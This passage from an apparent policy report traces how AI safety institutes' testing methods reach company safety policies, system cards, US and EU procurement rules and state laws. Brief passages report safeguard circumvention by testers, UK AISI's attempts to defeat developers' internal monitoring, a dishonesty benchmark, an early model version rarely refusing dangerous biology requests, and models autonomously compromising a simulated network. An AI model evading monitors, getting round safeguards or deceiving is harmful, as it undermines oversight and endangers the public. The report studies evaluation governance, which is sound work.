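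Governments helped the idea spread. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish policies of this kind, and four more have signed since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies METR had found by December 2025, up from three in August 2024.

| What the policy contains | Policies, out of 12 |
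|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use the model | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for not releasing a model | 9 |
| How often to run tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Elicitation of the model's full ability | 7 |

Elicitation is the rarest element and the closest to the institutes' own work. Where companies promise it, their wording is much like the institutes' guidance. OpenAI, for instance, treats any single attempt to draw out a model's ability as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. But the passages that METR quotes on elicitation and accountability don't mention Inspect or any institute's method. This is only weak evidence against the institutes' influence, because the Network's joint guide did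 not come out until July 2026 and a company can follow a method without naming it.

The counts also make the policies look more alike than they are. All twelve include some form of accountability, but NVIDIA's consists of internal teams and reviews. OpenAI promises outside tests of dangerous abilities if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and such tests are "available and feasible". Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year, and was unusually frank that the review would check whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they had worked. A company that invites such a review still takes more of a risk than one that doesn't.

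The policies also set pass marks, which the institutes have avoided. Under xAI's policy, a model is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test that the company developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The policy also requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. This standard is low, but because it is precise, outsiders can see that.

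### Industry's own guidance

The companies have also written shared guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's body for advanced AI safety. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* draws mainly on members' practices and describes three ways to judge whether a model is dangerous.

The least demanding method is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it is safe too. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think amateurs would need and lack. The most demanding method is to simulate a large part of the threat, for example by giving novices a harmless version of the task and measuring how much better they do with the model's help.

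These methods closely resemble the three tiers that UK AISI described in 2024, which also range from quick automated tests to trials with people. The resemblance doesn't show who influenced whom, because by then the institute and the companies were testing some of the same models together. None of the benchmarks that the Frontier Model Forum lists as commonly used came from an institute. The Forum also says that any method may be equally valid if it rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety, which leaves companies free to use an institute's method or their own.

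One evaluation can matter to many companies if they compare their own models with the older model it tested. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, says in its policy that it will presume its model is below a danger threshold if the model does worse on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. An institute's published assessment could be used to show that the other model is below the threshold. Companies that had never dealt with the institute would then be relying on its judgement, including any mistakes it had made.

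### Whose tests appear in the system cards

Unlike policies, which describe what a company intends to do, system cards report what it did. Two cards that OpenAI published in autumn 2026 show one company's practice, which may differ from that of others.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two sections on UK AISI's tests, one on *alignment* (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and one on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Together they take up about three of the first 70 pages, and a shorter section covers a test by Apollo Research. Most of the rest describes OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, groups its tests of dangerous abilities under the headings of the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.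 The danger levels are called "High" and "Critical".

So in this small sample, the company uses an institute's tests as one of several sources of evidence, within a structure it designed. It doesn't present them as the standard the model had to meet.

Private evaluators play a similar role. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own sets of hacking challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in one set, against 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its release. OpenAI supplied one early version with some of its outer safeguards switched off, and that version rarely refused a certain kind of dangerous biology request. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then provided an updated version that refused every request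 in that test. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout.

OpenAI changed the model after SecureBio, which has no government authority, reported a problem. An institute's influence on companies may therefore come more from its skill and its access to unreleased models than from being part of a government.

### Who led whom

The dates suggest that companies and METR led on safety policies and that the institutes followed. In September 2024, a year after the first policy appeared, UK AISI invited submissions to a planned conference intended to speed up the writing of such policies. It then published templates for *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and in February 2025 it explained how developers could use them to put their policies into practice. Elicitation has a similar history. The three policies that METR compared in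 August 2024 already promised tests to bring out a model's full abilities, almost two years before the Network published its joint advice.

The institutes have a better claim to have led on tools. Inspect replaced software that Apollo had written for itself, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals follow a 2024 UK AISI standard that requires programmers to test the tools and scorers they write. UK AISI has also gone beyond testing finished models. In July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally, and in October it set out which technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. It plans to develop these practices with industry, which will make it harder still to tell whether the institute or the companies are leading.

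Writing down what good companies already do can be worthwhile because it gives newer and less careful companies something to copy. But doing so is unlikely to require much of the companies that supplied the practices.

### Two findings and OpenAI's response

GPT-5 is still the clearest reported case of an institute's tests changing a model before release, because OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that UK AISI had found. CAISI, the US institute, also tested OpenAI's products that year. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of a company announcement, says that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and found new vulnerabilities in the released version.

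The GPT-5 case shows that OpenAI acted on the institute's findings, but not that it would have delayed the model if the fixes had proved difficult. The institute's work also didn't give other companies a standard to follow, because they can't download and run a search done by specialists with special access.

It is also hard to know how many weaknesses the specialists missed, but having two teams search separately gives an estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, of which 4 are the same. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 12, which suggests that it finds about a third of all weaknesses and that there are about 30 in total. The true total would probably be higher, since both teams tend to find the easy ones. The teams have found 18 between them, so a company that fixed all 18 could say that it had fixed everything the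 testers found, even though probably 12 or more weaknesses would remain.

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by Britain's science department, DSIT, in December 2025, says that the institute could still get around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

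On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute said the models' behaviour supported OpenAI's view that both had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report.

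The institute's result cannot have caused GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September that the model had reached that level, and the company had said earlier that it could not rule this out. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release on 17 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. That was early enough to inform OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI had already given the model's predecessor the same rating. The institute's contribution was to check the company's claim independently, which is useful to anyone who doubts a company's judgement of its own products.

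Under OpenAI's policy, a model can reach the Critical level in two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. A test on one simulated network provides little evidence of the first ability, but it fits the second better because the institute gave the models a goal and no hints.

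Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the test's limits. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, the network was small and had no security team watching it, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

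Repeating the attack does not remove these limits. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78), but much weaker evidence of how it would perform on a different network.

The institute ran the test and compared the result with a threshold set by OpenAI, which also decided what safeguards should follow. According to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version has tighter protections and requires extra checks on people who want wider access. A government institute has thus helped confirm a company's rating on the company's own scale. OpenAI's scale may become the de facto standard for dangerous hacking ability if other institutes and companies begin to use it.

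Zero Energy itself is unlikely to become a lasting standard. The institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The test can still show whether weaker models are catching up, but the institute will need a harder one to distinguish between the strongest models.

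## Purchasing documents: where government buyers use these tests

AI companies mostly decide which outside tests to run and report. A large customer can take that decision away from them, to a degree that depends on the wording of its purchasing documents. Some documents only *inform* the buyer, for example by explaining how to read a benchmark score. Others include instructions to *ask* suppliers for test evidence, which the buyer can weigh as it likes. A contract can also make a test result a *condition*, so that a supplier whose model falls short loses the sale or the payment.

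### The agreement between CAISI and GSA

The most direct link between an institute and a government buyer is the memorandum CAISI signed with the General Services Administration (GSA) in March 2026. GSA negotiates deals that other federal agencies can use. It also runs USAi, which it describes as a secure environment where agencies can test and adopt AI. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). Any test method GSA builds into USAi could therefore reach more than 40 agencies without their having to look for it.

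NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes planned guidelines for assessing a system before an agency deploys it and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards. CAISI will also help GSA develop ways to test performance and security in the work staff actually do. For an agency that handles benefit claims, this might mean testing the model on the kinds of letters claimants send. GSA's announcement adds that CAISI will help GSA select and interpret benchmarks, and that the two bodies will write "clear evaluation guidelines and checklists" for other agencies.

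The checklists could end up with more influence than the tools. A contracting officer in a small agency can complete a checklist from a supplier's brochure without running any tests, and the file may look much like that of an agency that ran them. Whether this happens will depend on what the checklists require. An instruction such as "Attach the logs of your own test" is harder to satisfy with a brochure than a question such as "Has the supplier evaluated the model?"

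Nine days after the announcement, a NIST (2026) presentation listed the draft AI 800-2 under a White House instruction to publish guidelines that federal agencies can use for their own evaluations. The same slide described the goal as guidelines for "frontier developers". All of this informs buyers, but neither announcement of the agreement requires an agency to use CAISI's methods or a supplier to pass a test.

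### What the White House budget office requires

The binding instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. OMB's April 2025 memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, requires agencies to test suppliers' products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the product, perhaps every quarter.

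The memo requires an agency that runs its own evaluation to use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the supplier shouldn't have access to it. If the agency lets the supplier do the testing, the results must be detailed enough, where practicable, for someone else to verify or reproduce them. The contract must also describe the supplier's test procedures, and it can't stop the agency from sharing the results internally.

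These are good rules, and they resemble the institutes' later advice on keeping some questions private. But the OMB memo cites neither NIST nor CAISI, and it came out almost ten months before the draft AI 800-2. The memo mentions general-purpose test methods only in a list of government work it does not cover. An agency could follow much of the institutes' advice without having read any of it, so counting citations can understate agreement on how to test as well as overstate it.

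For most purchases, the memo requires agencies to test where they can. It is stricter about "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety or access to housing. Contracts for these systems must ensure compliance with the minimum practices in a companion memo, which include testing before deployment and an impact assessment, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. Testing is therefore a condition of the purchase, but the system doesn't have to achieve a particular result.

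The provision in OMB's memo that comes closest to a pass mark is optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version of a product meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, or that the supplier go back to the old version if the new one fails. This may be the most useful idea in the memo because developers replace their models so often.

OMB's second memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how agencies should follow President Trump's July 2025 order to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask every supplier of a language model for its acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guides for users, and a way to report bad outputs. If an agency thinks it needs more, it can request the results and methods of the supplier's bias tests, or benchmark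 scores for honesty and accuracy, though OMB doesn't specify a benchmark.

In the memo, OMB tells agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so that they can end a contract when a supplier has broken the rules and refuses to correct the problem. A low score doesn't trigger this penalty. The requirement is still to provide evidence, but suppliers now have more reason to comply.

OMB's request for system cards also brings institutes' results into federal purchasing indirectly. An agency that asks for the system card of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra will receive two sections on UK AISI's tests without having requested them. But OpenAI publishes the card anyway. Showing that OMB's request changed anything would require finding a test that developers began to run or report because of it.

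Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. The complaint about self-evaluation seems right. A common way to test for political bias is to ask matching questions about opposing parties or causes, and a supplier that writes the questions can pick ones its model handles well. The hidden test data in the April memo would help with this if the agency has people who can build such a test.

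The Defense Department followed in October 2026 with template language for its own tenders and contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask how a supplier trained and evaluated its model, and that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to written notice of an output that seems to break the rules. Officials can adapt the language to the complexity and risk of each purchase. These templates also let officials ask for evidence without setting a required score.

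The institutes' best-known tests check whether a model will help with hacking or biological weapons and whether its safeguards can be bypassed, while OMB's second memo covers political bias and factual accuracy. CAISI's closest work, which NIST lists among its evaluations, tests whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. Those results will rarely decide a federal purchase, because OMB already tells agencies to favour American AI.

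OMB's second memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. A lapse would be a fair test of why agencies ask for cards. The requests should fade if agencies make them only because OMB requires it, as the theory of coercive pressure predicts, but will probably continue if agencies have found the cards useful.

### GSA's right to test

GSA went further in a contract clause issued on 28 September 2026 and effective from 19 October. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the passage that lets the government run its own automated tests of a model's safety, bias, truthfulness and anything else it chooses.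 The government can also suspend use of the model at any time.

The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the supplier dealt with the problem. It would also have let the government test without warning on undisclosed benchmarks, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

This clause comes closer than anything else in the American purchasing documents to making a test result a condition, since a bad result can stop the work. But the passage FedScoop quotes specifies no benchmark or score, and the government doesn't need a test result to suspend a model. Suppliers therefore can't train for a known test, though they also can't tell what standard they have to meet. If GSA uses CAISI's methods, as their agreement makes more likely, those methods could become binding in practice without any contract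 naming them. CAISI's methods could remain advice if GSA buys a commercial testing tool instead.

The clause does draw on two NIST documents, but to define its terms rather than to set tests. Its definition of an open component follows the treatment of open-source software in NIST's catalogue of security controls, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, or operate and monitor AI, categories taken from an appendix to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The appendix lists testing and evaluation as a separate category, outside these four. A count of contracts that cite the framework would therefore include every contract with this clause, even though GSA took categories of work from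 the framework and not tests.

One duty in the clause could lead contractors to test more. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any change that materially weakens the model's guardrails, increases its bias or makes its answers worse. To detect this, the contractor has to compare the model before and after the change, which may take a larger test than it expects. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 5% of dangerous requests and an update raises this to 10%. At the usual 5% significance level, a contractor that tries 200 dangerous requests on each version will miss the increase about half the time. It would need about 430 per version to detect the increase four times out of five.

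The contractor may also prefer not to look for violations, since a firm that runs few tests will have less to report. The 72-hour deadline for reporting material violations of the clause starts when the contractor has "actual knowledge" of them, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

By early December 2026 the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks. It shows what GSA demands of suppliers, but not whether any of them has changed its testing in response. Better evidence of such a change would be contractors' test records from before and after October, or a case in which GSA suspended a model because of GSA's own assessment and the developer then changed the model.

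### From the agency to the subcontractor

To see how the duty to report a weakened model passes from one company to another, suppose an agency buys an AI assistant to draft replies to letters from the public. The prime contractor, which signs the contract, builds the assistant on a commercial model. A cloud company runs the model on its own servers, and a small firm that has never sold to the government checks the assistant's logs for errors. A separate AI developer trained the model but never sees the letters.

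The agency puts GSA's clause in its tender, and the clause binds the prime contractor that wins. The contractor must pass the relevant terms on to subcontractors that do the listed kinds of work and handle government data, including the cloud company and the log-checking firm. Both now need a procedure for noticing problems and reporting them up the contracting chain, and the small firm may well use the same procedure for its private customers. Cyber Essentials certificates spread to small suppliers in a similar way.

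In this example the duty doesn't apply to the developer because it handles no government data, even though it knows most about how the model has changed. The duty would apply if the developer itself ran the model for the agency. The prime contractor remains responsible and has to get the information by other means. Legal 500 advises contractors to cover this in their agreements with suppliers, but a small contractor has little bargaining power over a leading AI company. OMB acknowledges in its second memo that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

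GSA narrowed the chain after companies disagreed about who should have to comply. The software trade group BSA wanted the clause to cover only the developers of language models, arguing that firms that merely provide access to a model probably couldn't comply. Nvidia, which releases models of its own, wanted the opposite. Nvidia executive Bruce Andrews wrote in a comment quoted by FedScoop that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GSA's final wording ties the obligations to the data. This is reasonable for a clause mainly about protecting data, since a developer can't control what strangers do with a model they have downloaded. But it means the clause can miss the firms whose testing matters most for safety.

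Evidence can become weaker as it passes from subcontractors to prime contractors to the agency. Prime contractors show that they comply through subcontractors' signed statements and records of their own checks, according to the *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* alert. They may also rely on existing audits and certificates, including a FedRAMP security authorisation. A FedRAMP authorisation is good evidence of how a cloud service protects data, but it provides very little evidence of whether a recent update made the model more likely to give dangerous advice.

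### Britain, Japan and Singapore

Britain has put more effort into the people who test AI than into contract terms. In September 2025 its science department published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which proposed a consortium of interested organisations to work on a code of ethics and, in time, professional certification for assessors. The government has also given departments optional tender questions about whether bidders used AI to write their bids, but these do not cover test results. Neither the roadmap nor the questions make a UK AISI test a condition of sale. Certified assessors could still matter more than another guide, because buyers without technical staff need someone to interpret the results.

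Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI in May 2025. It gives ministries check sheets for choosing suppliers and drafting contracts, which standardize the information they request from suppliers. The Japanese AI Safety Institute had already published guides on what to evaluate and on red-teaming. An official could use these to judge whether a supplier's tests are competent, which is hard to tell from a tick beside "safety measures" alone.

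Singapore has worked mainly with private companies. In a 2025 pilot, the government's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the Moonshot software, matched 17 organisations that used generative AI in their products with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot tested whole applications instead of models alone, and participants often found that ready-made test data did not suit them. Singapore used the lessons in its voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications, which the Network's joint guide cites. Of these three countries' approaches, Singapore's depends least on government purchasing, and it may suit firms that would never bid for a public contract.

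### Private buyers and insurers

Some private buyers ask for similar evidence. The *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) from the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, asks suppliers whether anyone has red-teamed their system or assessed its impact. Suppliers must provide copies or explain why these are unavailable, which makes the question harder to skip. But the ACLU campaigns against harmful uses of algorithms and is probably more demanding than most customers, so its questionnaire is weak evidence of what ordinary companies ask for.

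Insurers could exert more pressure because they can charge more to cover an untested system. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, offers insurance for AI agents and audits them against its own standard, AIUC-1, which draws partly on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Other insurers have moved towards excluding AI, and an insurer that excludes it altogether has no reason to ask how it was tested. Since January 2026, standard policy forms from the data company Verisk have let American insurers exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover.

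### Who can use the evidence, and who can supply it

Most contracting officers are not trained to judge an AI evaluation. If two suppliers report high scores on different bias tests, an officer can't tell which model is less biased, and OMB's second memo doesn't help because it leaves the choice of test open. A shared service such as USAi is a sensible response because a few specialists can test a model once for dozens of agencies. But CAISI's budget is small, and a central test can't cover every agency's use.

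Gathering evidence also costs small suppliers relatively more. If the tests and legal paperwork cost, say, $150,000 a year, that would be 0.3% of federal sales for a firm selling $50 million a year and 15% for one selling $1 million. PSC raised concerns about disproportionate burdens in its comments on GSA's June draft. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports similar concerns that the Pentagon's guidance could deter smaller contractors from competing and that officials could apply its broad language unevenly. Officials' freedom to adapt the templates could make this better or worse. A careful official can ask a small supplier for less, but the supplier won't know that when it decides whether to bid.

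Agencies also choose suppliers for reasons unrelated to tests, such as price and nationality. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, GSA's clause requires contractors to use systems developed and run in the United States as much as possible, and to disclose changes made to a model at a foreign government's request.

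The Pentagon has also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company is challenging in court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Anthropic is among the companies that have given UK AISI access to their models, but that cooperation did not prevent the designation. A company is unlikely to win much business from a department that regards it as a risk, even with a good test score.

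## Laws and formal standards that take up the test methods

A law applies to every firm in its scope, not only to those that want to sell to a particular buyer. None of the main AI laws in the EU or the American states requires developers to run a safety institute's tests. Several refer to standards, frameworks or best practice, and how much these references matter depends on what happens to firms that ignore them.

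### Four legal routes

Under *direct citation*, a law names a document and requires firms or agencies to follow it, as US rules do with FIPS 140 for federal encryption. Lawmakers must also choose which edition to cite. If they cite the current one, the law may soon require an obsolete test, but citing "the latest version" lets the publisher change people's legal duties by editing the document.

A *safe harbour* protects a firm from liability if it followed a named framework. Ohio created one for data breaches in 2018. A business whose security programme reasonably conforms to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, or to one of several alternatives, can use that as a defence when customers sue. The law doesn't require businesses to follow any of these frameworks.

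A *duty to explain* requires a firm to publish how it has used recognised standards, without requiring it to use any. The duty works only if somebody reads the explanations and can penalise firms for bad ones.

The last route is a court's or regulator's view of *reasonable care*, which usually comes after something has gone wrong. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a firm is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

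B < P × L

Suppose a safety test costs $500,000 and would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is $1 million, so a developer that skips the test looks careless. If an institute then publishes the test as free software and the cost falls to $50,000, skipping it looks careless even if it cuts the chance by only 0.01 points, an expected benefit of $100,000. An institute can therefore raise the standard of care by making a test cheaper, even if the test isn't in any statute.

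Common practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, even though most of the industry hadn't adopted them. By the same reasoning, a developer that ran all the usual tests could still be held liable if those tests didn't cover an obvious danger.

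### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those that pose what it calls systemic risk. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains one way to meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary but adequate way to show compliance. It lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

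Meta refused to sign the code, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025), so it has to show compliance in some other way. Under the Act, the code is a means of demonstrating compliance, and only a formal European standard creates a presumption of it. The firm therefore slightly overstates the code's effect when it says it thinks signatories should enjoy a "presumption of compliance". The code may still affect companies that don't sign it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that it also informs how the Commission judges the alternatives they propose.

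Appendix 3 of the safety chapter governs the tests. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, sets out three qualities that a full evaluation must have.

| Quality | Meaning | Some ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is accurate for the test setting | Enough questions, adequate statistical power, keeping test data out of training, repeated runs |
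| External validity | The result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test | Recording how the test environment differs from real use |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Outside replication, sharing code with the EU AI Office, using public tools and technical standards |

Developers must also elicit the model's capabilities with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and test it with the kinds of tools it will have in real products. Evaluators must have adequate time, and the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. That is longer than the week or two UK AISI described for its quickest tier of testing.

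The appendix contains no test questions or pass marks. Each developer must define its own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. Two developers could both follow the appendix and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

Much of this resembles NIST's draft AI 800-2 and the Network's joint guide, but the code came out six months before the draft and a year before the guide. If there was any borrowing, the institutes probably borrowed from the code, though all three documents could have drawn on the same earlier research. The code does name the Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as an example of a body whose information developers should consider when they list possible risks, if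 the AI Office has endorsed the body for that purpose.

The institutes may have more influence through two definitions in the code. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as best, and the "state of the art" is the forefront of research beyond that. Appendix 3 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, so if UK AISI published a better elicitation technique, signatories' duties could rise without anyone amending the code. This is a direct way for a de facto standard to acquire legal force. The definition of best practice also gives the companies some control over the standard that the AI Office will hold them to.

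The code requires developers to use independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty. How often companies use this exception will depend on how many evaluators qualify, a question the AI Office has discussed at a workshop, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

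### What enforcement has added

The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Two days earlier, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had explained how its safety work matched the code. OpenAI had already been testing its models for years, so the timing suggests that enforcement affected how it presents its tests, but gives little evidence of whether enforcement changed the tests themselves.

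The AI Office is also filling in details that the code left open. At a July meeting of its taskforce with signatories, it said companies' risk assessments could draw on data about how people actually use a model, according to the German report *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). It would accept "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a company judge its model by the danger it adds to what rivals' models already pose. Such explanations aren't law, but companies can learn from them how the regulator is likely to view their risk assessments.

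The code's measure on who inside a company is responsible for risk is much easier to turn into a checklist than external validity, which has no similarly simple check. The code presumes that a company has met the measure if it has assigned oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance to suitable people, as appropriate for the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of these provisions published in October, includes a detailed checklist for the measure. A regulator can confirm from an organisation chart that a risk committee exists, but will need much more evidence to find out whether the company acts on its advice.

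So far the code hasn't produced common tests. GovAI finds that developers' biological-risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that the evaluations mostly cover ordinary public releases and less consistently cover special access programmes, which may change the risk.

The AI Office also cannot easily check what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament, complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices after recent incidents. Such requests for information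 are the mildest of its powers, which also include fines and removing a model from the market. A fine for a poor evaluation would be much stronger evidence that Appendix 3 has become a standard.

### Four American states

California's *SB 53* (2025) relies on making developers explain their approach to safety. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they "approach" ten matters, including incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" and using third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

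The California Governor's Office (2025) overstated this duty by summarising it as describing how the company "has incorporated" such standards. A company could apparently comply by explaining that it had considered the Network's joint guide and preferred its own methods. It must also publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model, but it could lawfully report that none did. The provisions on frameworks do not mention NIST or any institute.

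SB 53 is stricter about compliance. A company must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If its framework says it keeps 20% of test questions for the final score, as the Network suggests, that rule of thumb becomes a legal duty for the company. This should reduce the gap between policy and practice, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to choose vaguer wording that is harder to violate, such as "we use appropriate evaluation methods."

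Brookings, an American think tank, argues that California's SB 53 effectively sets a national compliance standard because companies are unlikely to vary their safety practices by state. That seems right for the requirement to publish a framework, but the law doesn't tell companies what to test. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a federal copy of the law would be hard to keep up to date. California can revise its law more easily because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to key definitions annually. The group wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards.

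New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks, but it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. A new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Both laws use ideas similar to the institutes', but neither makes any institute's test compulsory.

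Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile, from 2024, applies the AI Risk Management Framework to systems that generate content such as text and images. A firm can also use the defence if it finds the violation through its own testing, including attempts to break its safeguards. This sensibly rewards firms for looking for problems, but few are likely to need the defence because the law mostly prohibits intentional harms, such as building a system in order to discriminate unlawfully.

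Colorado's 2024 AI act would have given NIST's framework a larger role. Organisations that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, would have had to take reasonable care. They could have demonstrated this with a risk programme consistent with the framework, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the original will never take effect and that the new act drops the duty of care.

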